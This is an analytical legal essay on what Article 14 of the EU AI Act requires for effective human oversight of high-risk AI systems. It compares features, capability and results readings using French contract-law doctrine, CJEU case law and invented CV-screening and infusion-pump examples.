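# Design-based and outcome-based tests of effective human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

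## What Article 14 requires, and the question it leaves open

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification and the screening of job applicants.

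The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or commissions its development, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer or a hospital, uses the system under its own authority and assigns oversight to particular people, the overseers. The provider clearly has to give the overseers oversight features, such as an override button, a confidence display, an alert or a set of instructions. It is much less clear how well the overseers have to perform with these features for the provider to comply.

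### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the provision from the consolidated version of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that the systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during the period of use. Providers must meet this duty before sale, but the oversight happens afterwards, in an office or a ward that the provider does not run.

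Under paragraph 2, oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from using the system for its intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, according to the definitions printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law. An employer that buys a tool to rank applicants and then uses it to decide whom to dismiss would be a plausible example. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management and accuracy, so oversight is partly meant to catch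 errors that better data and testing have failed to remove.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to implement, or do both. For example, a confidence score on the screen is a built-in measure, while a rule that a second recruiter looks at every rejection is one the deployer would carry out. The provider must still identify the deployer's measures before the product goes on sale.

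Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor its operation, with a view among other things to detecting and addressing anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output, above all where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on;
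- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

An inspector could confirm much of points (d) and (e) by testing the controls in the interface. Points (a) to (c) describe states of mind, which are harder to verify. An inspector can easily check that a system comes with a leaflet on automation bias, but the leaflet is weak evidence that a tired caseworker remains aware of the bias. The central dispute over the wording is how much "enabled" demands here and how much "effectively" adds to it.

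Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a system that matches faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two-person check is the only rule in Article 14 that requires a specific human act in each case. A deployer can still satisfy it when the match is false, if both people mistakenly confirm the match.

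### Who answers for what

Article 14 describes the system, while other provisions establish who is responsible for compliance. *Article 16*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, first requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Article 14. Providers must also demonstrate that compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

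Before sale, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether it fulfils the Section 2 requirements. After sale, the provider carries out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. *Guía vigilancia poscomercialización*, a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), notes that the Act calls for a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, and its annexes include indicators on what users do with the system.

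Harmonised standards are European technical standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and they are meant to make the conformity assessment easier. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies in charge, missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The draft relevant to Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until the standards bodies finish it and the Official Journal cites it, providers have no harmonised standard on human oversight and must work out for themselves what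 "effectively" means.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must use the system in line with the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It can decide how to organise its own staff and resources for oversight. It must monitor the system's operation, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use.

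This split matters whenever oversight fails, because a count of missed errors does not show whether the provider or the deployer caused them. The provider may have designed an interface on which nobody could have spotted the errors, or the deployer may have given a good interface to an untrained reviewer with too little time to check the files.

### When the rules apply, and who has interpreted them so far

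None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its recitals attribute the change to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

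The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it narrowed the article's scope for some Annex I products. The Commission may now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product legislation already gives equivalent protection. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation.

Some older products are also exempt. If a provider lawfully placed even one unit of a type and model on the market before the cut-off, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It has no end date for systems used by private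 employers, so some could still be using a CV-screening tool in the 2030s that never had to satisfy Article 14.

No authority can enforce Article 14 yet, so there is little interpretation of it. The Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidelines on the requirements themselves are to follow. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* adds that the draft treats human oversight as a prerequisite for compliance under Article 14. This confirms that the duty exists but gives providers little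 detail about what it requires. The European Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

One national authority, AESIA, has gone further with its *Guía vigilancia humana* (2025), which takes providers and deployers through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The agency says in one place that the article requires high-risk systems to have the technical capabilities needed for oversight. Elsewhere it treats oversight as effective only if the overseers actually control the system and can deal with the risks that arise from using it. The first description seems to set a requirement for the system's features, while the second seems to concern what people can actually do.

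In the guide's introductory example, a faulty sensor leads an insulin pump system to propose the wrong dose, no doctor reviews the proposal, and the patient injects it. There is no oversight in this case, and a system whose design left no room for oversight would fail Article 14 on any reading. The example does not address the harder case, in which a doctor reviews the dose but misses the error. AESIA presents the guide as non-binding advice until harmonised standards arrive, and plans to update it in light of the Omnibus.

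The Court of Justice has not yet had occasion to answer this question. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two references from national courts, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first cases before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions directly. Both concern Article 86, which gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis, at least for now. The earlier case came from the Sofia District Court in November 2024, after a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills and the customer objected to the automatic calculation of the fees. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the case raises 17 questions, including on human review. But a right to have a decision explained or reviewed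 afterwards belongs to the person affected, whereas Article 14 concerns how a provider builds the product.

### An invented example: the CV-screening tool

In this invented case, a provider sells a CV-screening tool that recommends interviewing or rejecting each applicant. The tool first reaches the market after 2 December 2027, so Article 14 applies in full. A recruiter sees every recommendation and makes the final choice. The tool has an override button, shows a confidence score and the main reasons for each recommendation, and comes with a training module that warns about automation bias. An employer uses it for six months, and it makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. The recruiters reverse 20 of the wrong recommendations and 10 of the right ones.

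| | Recruiter reverses | Recruiter accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Right recommendation | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

The hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseers reject, is 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent. The false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs that they wrongly reject, is 10 out of 9,800, or about 0.1 per cent. The employer made 190 wrong decisions, counting the 180 errors the recruiters let through and the 10 they introduced, compared with the 200 it would have made if nobody had checked. Calculating these figures requires knowing the ground truth, the correct answer for each applicant, which is a large assumption in real recruitment.

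The provider has not broken Article 14 on a features reading, which asks whether suitable oversight features are present and documented. An inspector applying a design test would check the system, its interface and its documents, but would not consider the 180 missed errors. The inspector would find the training module for points (a) and (b) of paragraph 4, the confidence score and explanation panel for point (c), and the override button for point (d). Point (e) is easy to satisfy because the tool only makes recommendations, so a recruiter can halt it safely by closing it.

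Under a capability reading, the test is whether representative overseers, in foreseeable conditions, can use those features to detect and correct errors. The six-month record is then only a warning sign. Suppose the employer allowed its recruiters ten seconds per application. The low hit rate might reflect the employer's failure to give them the support that Article 26 requires, and ordinary recruiters given a sensible amount of time in a trial might catch 150 errors out of 200. The provider would then have a good defence, unless it could have foreseen that employers would rush their recruiters this way. In that case, it should have designed for ten seconds per application. If the recruiters in the trial also caught only 20, the provider would be in breach, however complete its list of features.

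Under a results reading, oversight is effective only if overseers catch enough errors in use. The provider would have serious difficulty meeting that test, because nine in ten errors still reached the applicants even though its tool had a full set of oversight features. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, and the provider could reply that 98.1 per cent of the final decisions were right.

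## Duties of means, duties of result, and three readings of Article 14

In the CV-screening example, 180 wrong recommendations got past the recruiters. The three readings differ on whether the provider owed a better outcome or only a tool that made one possible. Contract lawyers in France and Belgium have worked on the same kind of problem for a century and sort duties into two types. An obligation of means requires a person to take certain measures or care, and failure to achieve the hoped-for result is not by itself a breach. An obligation of result requires a person to bring about a stated result, and failure to do so is a breach unless an accepted excuse applies.

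### The doctor and the carrier

Scholars usually credit the distinction to the French jurist René Demogue, who proposed it in a 1925 treatise on the law of obligations. Colson (2024), in *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat*, explains that later writers used it to resolve an apparent contradiction in the Napoleonic Civil Code. Article 1137 required anyone looking after a thing to take the care of a "bon père de famille", roughly a sensible householder, so a diligent person was not liable. Under Article 1147, a person who failed to perform a contract owed damages unless they could prove that an external cause had prevented them, and diligence alone was no defence. The writers assigned Article 1137 to obligations of means and Article 1147 to obligations of result. Diesse (2004), in *Les applications de l’article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004*, finds another account no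 less convincing, in which Demogue studied how courts decided contract cases and noticed that they sometimes expected ordinary diligence and sometimes a precise act.

The standard contrast is between a doctor, who has a duty of means, and a carrier, who has a duty of result. France's Cour de cassation held in 1936 that a doctor owes a patient conscientious and attentive care, in line with established science. The doctor does not guarantee a cure, because a cure is never certain. Belgian law holds carriers responsible for getting people and goods to their destination within the agreed time, except in cases of chance or force majeure (an event outside the carrier's control).

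In practice, the distinction mainly affects what each side has to prove. Under a duty of means, a patient who is still ill has to prove that the doctor was at fault. Under a duty of result, a customer whose goods never arrived has to prove only that, and the carrier then has to prove an external cause. Colson adds that the distinction also decides who loses when nobody can establish what caused the damage. That would matter for human oversight, since a log may record that a recruiter accepted a bad recommendation but not why.

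The label of means or result applies to a particular duty, not to a whole profession. Colson cites a 2007 Antwerp judgment that treated operating on the correct knee as an obligation of result. A 2009 Liège judgment, which Colson also cites, treated meeting a lawyer's deadlines the same way, though neither the surgeon nor the lawyer guaranteed the final outcome.

### Deciding which duty someone owes

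The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts are model rules that businesses can adopt for their contracts. Article 5.1.4, reproduced with its official comments in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, makes the French distinction under different names. A party with a "duty to achieve a specific result" must achieve it, while a party with a "duty of best efforts" must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. In the comments' example, a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has failed to perform. A distributor who promises best efforts to expand sales must take steps such as advertising and visiting customers, but does not have to reach a particular sales figure.

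Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for deciding which duty a party owes, and the list is not exhaustive:

- (a) How the contract expresses the obligation. A builder who says that the work "will be completed before 31 December" owes a result, while one who undertakes to try owes best efforts.
- (b) The price and other terms. An unusually high price, or a penalty for missing the result, may indicate a duty of result.
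- (c) The degree of risk normally involved. A space agency whose past launches failed 22 per cent of the time does not guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, but a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June owes the steel.
- (d) The other party's ability to influence performance. A company that trains a customer's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, because that depends partly on whether the customer sends them, how competent they are and whether they pay attention.

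These factors were written for contracts between businesses, so they apply to a regulatory duty like Article 14 only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because Belgian courts have used the distinction outside contract law. Colson cites a 2017 Brussels judgment that treated the Belgian state's duty to organise a trial within a reasonable time as an obligation of result.

The training example in factor (d) is the closest match. The deployer chooses the overseers, trains them and sets their workload, so it is hard to say that the provider must ensure a given number of errors are caught. Factor (c) also weighs against a duty of result for catching errors, because success is uncertain, but it supports one for simpler tasks. Making a stop button that reliably halts the system is more like delivering steel than launching a satellite. Article 14 could therefore contain duties of both types. The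 UNIDROIT comments accept this mixture for machine repair, where a firm may owe best efforts on the repair in general and a specific result on replacing certain parts.

Other criteria favour a stricter duty. According to Colson, courts more readily find an obligation of result when the party who owes it is a professional or when failure could cause bodily injury. Many providers of high-risk systems are professionals, and makers of medical AI are professionals whose failures could injure patients.

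The other party's role is also less straightforward than the training example suggests. Diesse cites a 1955 judgment from Amiens about a fairground ride. The operator owed an obligation of result for customers' safety when the customers were passive, but only an obligation of means when they took a particularly active part. If a court applied this test to Article 14, its answer would depend on whom it treated as the customer. The deployer and the overseer are active, but the job applicant or patient, whose rights and safety the article protects, usually has little or no influence over the oversight.

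### Criticisms of the distinction

One objection is that two categories are too few, and the UNIDROIT comments acknowledge that they do not cover every situation. Colson describes a scale of six obligations developed by courts and scholars. It runs from a lightened obligation of means, under which the court judges people by their own usual standards, to a guarantee, under which not even force majeure is an excuse. One obligation in between is the attenuated obligation of result, under which the claimant has to prove only that the result was not achieved, but the other party can avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. Belgium included only the two basic categories in Article 5.72 of its new Civil Code, in force since January 2023. Colson welcomes the codification but regrets that it leaves out the intermediate categories.

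Diesse's more damaging complaint is that, in practice, courts move imperceptibly between a reinforced obligation of means and an attenuated obligation of result, and often adjust liability on other grounds. The label may then do little more than record a decision the judge reached for different reasons. He also observes that courts add implied duties, such as a duty to inform, that are often obligations of result and spare claimants the difficulty of proving a lack of diligence.

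These criticisms are a reason to doubt that the distinction can settle the meaning of Article 14. Calling the article an obligation of means would not establish how much care the provider must take or who bears the burden of proof, so each of those points needs its own argument.

### Data security: a comparable question in EU law

The Court of Justice's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), Case C-340/21, concerned a duty that resembles Article 14 in several ways. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure the data. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the IT system of Bulgaria's revenue agency and that personal data had appeared online. One of the more than six million people affected sued for 1,000 leva,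 about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The lower court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

The Court of Justice held that a breach by outsiders does not by itself show that the controller's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. The controller must also be able to show that its measures are appropriate, and the Court reasoned that this obligation would make no sense if the controller had to prevent every breach.

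The Court then held that a controller facing a claim for damages must prove that its measures were appropriate, because the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that they were not. National courts must also examine the substance of the measures. They first identify the specific risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then assess whether the measures suit those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. The analysis has to cover what the measures were, how the controller applied them and their practical effects on security, not only how the controller intended to comply. Courts do not always need an expert's report, and they may not automatically conclude from one that the measures were appropriate.

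The content of this duty is what French law calls an obligation of means, since the controller does not have to prevent every breach. The burden of proof, however, is closer to Colson's attenuated obligation of result. The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the judgment as the first to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements, so this combination is fairly new.

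If the Court reasoned the same way about Article 14, a count of missed errors would not establish a breach, nor would a complete list of features establish compliance. The provider would have to show that its measures suited the risks, and the assessment would include their practical effects. The analogy is limited because the GDPR asks for "appropriate" measures, while Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which may be more demanding. The controller is also trying to keep hackers out, whereas the provider designs the interface for overseers.

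### What the provider owes, and what proves it

Arguments about Article 14 easily confuse what the provider owes with the evidence that it has delivered it. An obligation of means does not correspond to a design test, nor an obligation of result to an outcome test, which looks at whether overseers catch errors.

The result owed under an obligation of result can be a capability. Diesse cites French decisions from 1971 onwards that require a dental surgeon to deliver an appliance that is usable and gives satisfaction. A court could enforce usability strictly without making the dentist responsible for a patient who does not use the appliance. Likewise, a provider could be obliged to supply a system with which ordinary overseers can catch errors. If they could not, the provider's efforts would be no defence, but it would not be responsible for every error that a particular overseer missed.

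Outcome data can also be evidence under an obligation of means. Suppose a provider that owes only reasonable care runs a trial in which recruiters catch 20 of 200 errors, then sells the tool unchanged. The trial is strong evidence that the provider did not take reasonable care. A provider that ran no trial might also be careless, if a competent firm in the same market would have run one.

Inspection alone can sometimes establish whether overseers are able to intervene. If the override button appears only after the system has sent a rejection letter, overseers cannot stop the letter, and no test with human subjects is needed to show this. A legal reading of Article 14 therefore does not dictate a single method of checking compliance, although it affects how much weight each kind of evidence carries.

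### The three readings defined

Legal writers have made little or no use of the means/result distinction when discussing Article 14. Italian scholarship comes closest. Zappalà (2026), in *Sorveglianza umana e diligenza nel controllo dell'algoritmo*, examines what standard of diligence employees owe when they oversee AI systems. She treats this duty as part of the employer's broader duty to organise training, skills and procedures so that oversight is effective. In her view, an employee can be liable only if the employer has first shown that it put all the necessary arrangements and feasible technical measures in place. Her analysis covers the deployer and the overseer, but not what the provider owes to either of them.

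Pellizzone, in *Principi generali dell'IA*, a commentary on Article 14, calls human oversight a procedural guarantee. She says the belief that it works better than checks by the AI system itself is a presumption that has yet to be proved. In her account, lawmakers insisted on human control for political and ethical reasons that do not depend on how well it works. If she is right, it would be surprising if they had made a product's legality depend on how many errors overseers catch. Her account is easier to reconcile with the features or capability reading, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

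The features, capability and results readings are therefore an analytical aid, not established doctrine. They distinguish three things a provider might owe, and each definition contains terms that a court would have to make precise.

Under the features reading, the provider only has to supply suitable, documented features. "Suitable" refers to their type and function. For example, an explanation panel would suit a system that makes recommendations, and a stop button would suit one that acts by itself. The provider can finish this work before the first sale. A court could enforce the duty strictly, as an obligation of result, but it would still be easy to meet because the only required result is that the features exist.

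The capability reading concerns what representative overseers can do with those features in foreseeable conditions. Representative overseers are the sort of people deployers will actually assign, trained as the instructions call for, not the provider's own engineers. Foreseeable conditions include the usual workload, interruptions and time limits. The test concerns a group, so the performance of one careless or brilliant recruiter does not settle whether the capability exists.

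Someone still has to decide how many errors the group must be able to catch and how many correct outputs it may wrongly reject, since a recruiter who reversed every recommendation would catch every error. Article 5.1.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles addresses a similar problem in contract law. Where a contract sets no standard, the quality of performance must be reasonable and not less than average. According to the comments, "reasonable" allows a judge to demand more when the market average is very poor. A comparable rule for Article 14 would prevent a provider from defending a bad interface by pointing to equally bad competitors.

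The capability reading also has a strict and a lenient version. Suppose a provider carefully tests its interface on a sensible sample of recruiters, who do well, but most recruiters later turn out to be unable to use it. The provider has breached an obligation of result, because the capability was never there, but it has met an obligation of means, at least until it learns of the problem.

The results reading, which looks at the errors that overseers actually catch in use, needs a threshold too. Under this reading, a provider with no available excuse gives something like a guarantee of other people's work. If the provider can excuse itself by proving that the deployer was at fault, the dispute moves back towards what competent overseers could have done with the interface.

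### Three hard cases

The following table gives the verdict of each reading on three invented cases.

| Case | Features reading | Capability reading | Results reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An override button that nobody can find in time | Met, unless "suitable" includes speed of use | Not met | Not met once too many errors get through |
| A well-tested interface used by a negligent deployer | Met | Met, unless the provider should have foreseen the negligence | Not met, unless the deployer's fault is an excuse |
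| A poor interface with a gifted overseer | Met, if the features are present and documented | Not met | Met where that overseer works |

A hospital system might adjust the rate of a drug infusion, applying each change after 20 seconds unless a nurse cancels it. The override button is three menus down, and nurses typically need 40 seconds to reach it. The manual describes the button accurately, so the system would pass a strict checklist of features. A defender of the features reading can answer that such a button is not "suitable", but has to justify that answer by how long nurses take to reach it. The features reading then reaches the right verdict only by relying on what overseers can do, which is the test the capability reading applies.

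Under the results reading, nobody can show that the provider has failed until the first wrong dose reaches a patient, although the defect was there on the day of sale. If the system makes no dosing errors in its first year, there are none to catch, and the hit rate for that year is undefined.

One example of a negligent deployer is an employer who buys a CV-screening tool that performed well in trials, where representative recruiters caught 150 of 200 errors. The instructions require trained reviewers and set a minimum time per application. The employer ignores them and tells a temporary worker to click through the whole list before lunch. The provider has complied with Article 14 under the features and capability readings, while the employer has probably breached its own duties under Article 26. Under the results reading, the provider is in breach because of conduct it does not control,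 unless the law allows an excuse.

Such an excuse could follow the reasoning in Case C-340/21, where the Court held that a breach committed by cybercriminals is not attributable to the controller unless the controller made it possible by failing in its own obligations. A provider could likewise argue that the employer's negligence is not attributable to the provider. The argument would be weaker if the provider had advertised the tool as a way to review 500 applications in a morning, because it would then have encouraged the rush.

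In the case of the gifted overseer, a CV-screening tool has every expected feature, but its explanations are so badly written that most recruiters learn nothing from them. Ordinary recruiters catch 20 of 200 errors. One employer has a recruiter with thirty years' experience who largely ignores the screen, reads the CVs herself and catches 180. The tool passes under the features reading because it has an explanation panel. It fails under the capability reading because she is not representative of recruiters. Under the results reading, it passes at her company but fails at the next employer, and it starts to fail at her company when she retires, even though the provider has not changed it.

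## What the words "enabled" and "effectively" require

When the Court of Justice interprets an EU regulation, it considers the wording, the context and the purpose. In the wording of Article 14, providers who want a lighter duty can point to "can be", "shall aim to", "are enabled" and "as appropriate and proportionate", while critics who want a stricter one can point to "effectively" and to the requirement that overseers be enabled "to correctly interpret" the output.

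### Phrases that suggest a duty of means

Paragraph 1 requires only that people "can" oversee the system effectively, so a provider does not breach it merely because a recruiter misses an error. This is a good argument against the results reading, but it gives little support to the features reading, because people cannot oversee a system with a full set of controls if nobody can use them in time. Whether people can oversee a system depends partly on the people, just as a road sign is legible only if drivers with ordinary eyesight can read it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the provider's obligation as shipping "an overseeable system", separate from the deployer's obligation to assign a competent overseer.

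Paragraph 2 states the purpose of oversight, which "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks. That wording sounds like an obligation of means, a duty to try rather than to succeed, but the standard for the provider's design is in paragraph 1. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the two paragraphs together. In their view, oversight measures must be capable of reducing risk, and "effectively" sets a minimum level they must reach. It would follow that overseers may sometimes miss errors, but that a provider may not sell a system that gives them no real chance of catching any.

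The phrase "are enabled" in paragraph 4 is the best support for a narrow duty, because enabling someone to do something is different from ensuring that they do it. Few authors defend the narrow reading at length. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), which analyses the text that negotiators had agreed by early 2024, comes closest. It states that the measures "must only provide for the possibility of correct interpretation", and that the choice of interpretation tools depends on the case.

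Griesel and Matschak also discuss a related duty in Article 9, which requires providers to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer. They think a provider can meet this duty fairly easily, by making a reasonable assessment without investigating. This supports the narrow reading, since a provider that need not find out who the overseers will be can hardly be required to prove how well they will perform. But Griesel and Matschak doubt that such a flexible rule suits high-risk systems, and they argue that providers should adapt oversight measures to the deployer's expected competence.

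Other works describe Article 14 in terms of features without arguing that features are enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the contents of paragraph 4 "design requirements", but objects that they presuppose a form of control that is hard to establish over AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This objection would be weak if paragraph 4 required only a documented stop button.

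*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a compliance checklist. Its questions on paragraphs 2 and 3 include which oversight measures the provider has implemented, whether it built them in before sale and whether it gave the deployer instructions. A provider could answer most of these questions from its files, without watching a recruiter use the tool. Whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, which is also on the checklist, is harder to answer that way.

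The last phrase, "as appropriate and proportionate", affects how much the provider must do to enable overseers, but leaves open whether enabling them means supplying features or giving them a real ability. The phrase seems inconsistent with a fixed result because, as Sterz and colleagues note, it means that not every system needs every item in paragraph 4. A tool that only sorts applications, for example, hardly needs an elaborate emergency stop. But proportionality can also make the duty heavier. Griesel and Matschak point out that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so the demands on oversight will generally be high.

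### Phrases that suggest more

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and the drafters could have left that word out. It presumably excludes some systems that have all the usual oversight features, such as a CV-screening tool that technically allows oversight but has an override button nobody notices.

A defender of the features reading can argue that paragraph 4 already explains what "effectively" means. Because it begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", a provider that has dealt with points (a) to (e) has arguably satisfied paragraph 1 as well. Sterz and colleagues instead treat the five points as indicators of effectiveness, and expect courts to examine separately whether the measures meet paragraph 1's overall requirement. Even if the list is complete, most of its points describe what overseers must be able to do or understand,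 and the defender still has to explain that wording.

Point (c) provides the clearest argument:

1. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are enabled "to correctly interpret" its output.
2. If typical overseers have the training that the instructions require and a reasonable amount of time, and most of them still misread the output, they were not able to interpret it correctly.
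3. The provider has therefore not enabled them to do so, whatever the interface contains.

Suppose the CV-screening tool prints a percentage beside each recommendation. Page 40 of the provider's manual explains that this is the system's confidence in the recommendation. In a trial, 70 of 100 trained recruiters read it as a score for the applicant, so a rejection marked "95%" looks to them like a mistake about an excellent candidate. The provider might pass under Griesel and Matschak's formula, because anyone who remembered the manual's explanation could interpret the percentage correctly, but it fails under the argument above.

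The second premise is the most open to objection. People often fail at things they are able to do because they are tired, hurried or careless, so one recruiter's misreading is weak evidence of inability. But carelessness is a poor explanation when 70 out of 100 trained people make the same mistake in fair conditions. The premise therefore holds for groups but not for individuals, and the argument supports the capability reading, not the results reading.

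Another reply relies on the rest of point (c), which takes into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". If no available method would make an output clear to most people, the provider may have done all it can. Griesel and Matschak ask whether the tools must also be state of the art. They suggest the wording might cover even outdated tools, provided they still lead to correct interpretations. That condition concerns what a tool achieves, so it is hard to apply without some evidence about its users.

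### Whether overseers must actually be aware of automation bias

Point (b) requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers may treat this as a simple duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is the legal standard because Article 14 explicitly requires oversight to be effective. That requirement would be meaningless, they argue, if nobody assessed whether measures to make overseers aware of automation bias had worked. They reject the argument that, because the text mentions only enabling awareness, the provider is not responsible for whether overseers are in fact aware of how prone they are to the bias. That argument also relies on the fact that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the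 deployer controls the workload and much else that causes the bias.

This reasoning gives stronger support to a duty to check whether a measure works than to a duty to ensure that it does. A provider could test its warning on representative recruiters, find that they have forgotten it after two weeks, replace it with periodic reminders and test again. That provider has taken effectiveness seriously even if some recruiters still forget. A provider that never tests cannot know whether its warning has any effect. Laux and Ruschemeier go further and suggest that automation bias in use could be evidence that the provider failed, although they recognise that the bias would be difficult to prove.

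They also accept that the text has limits, calling the wording of point (b) a "weak formulation" and suggesting that it may reflect how unsettled the psychology still is. In their view, point (b) does not require a provider to, for instance, predict how often overseers will wrongly accept or reject outputs and adjust the system's outputs to minimize the expected loss from those errors. They argue that if awareness alone proves insufficient, the word "effective" obliges providers to take proportionate measures against the bias, based on current research, but they do not say that providers must eliminate it.

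Measures against automation bias can also make people reject too many correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may tolerate this, since it mentions only the bias towards accepting the system's outputs. Lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of decision-making power to machines. Point (c) makes it doubtful that the Act tolerates excessive rejection, because a recruiter who distrusts every recommendation has not interpreted the output correctly either. A court that took point (c) seriously would have to consider the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

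### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues, whose fields include law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, offer the most detailed definition of effective oversight. They start from the aim of reducing risk and set out four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet to achieve it.

| Condition | Meaning | Counterpart in Article 14(4), according to Sterz and colleagues |
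|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Points (d) and (e) |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Points (a) and (c), and partly (b) |
| Self-control | The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out | Points (d) and (e), and partly (b) |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Little direct equivalent |

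The first condition excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. They add that time pressure can destroy causal power, as when an override is available for only a split second. The infusion system whose override button nurses cannot reach in time would fail this condition for the same reason. Self-control can fail even when the controls work. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, the oversight is ineffective.

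The definition is closest to the capability reading, because none of its four conditions is a count of caught errors. Sterz and colleagues list five technical design features that promote effectiveness, including intervention options and understandable outputs. All five help with causal power or epistemic access, but none helps with self-control or intentions, which depend on things such as training, motivation and job design. The deployer usually has more influence over these than the provider does.

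They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and say that an overseer must be effective enough for the context. They don't specify how much is enough, and they expect the courts to spend the coming years working it out. A provider therefore can't use the definition to decide whether catching 120 out of 200 errors in a trial is good enough.

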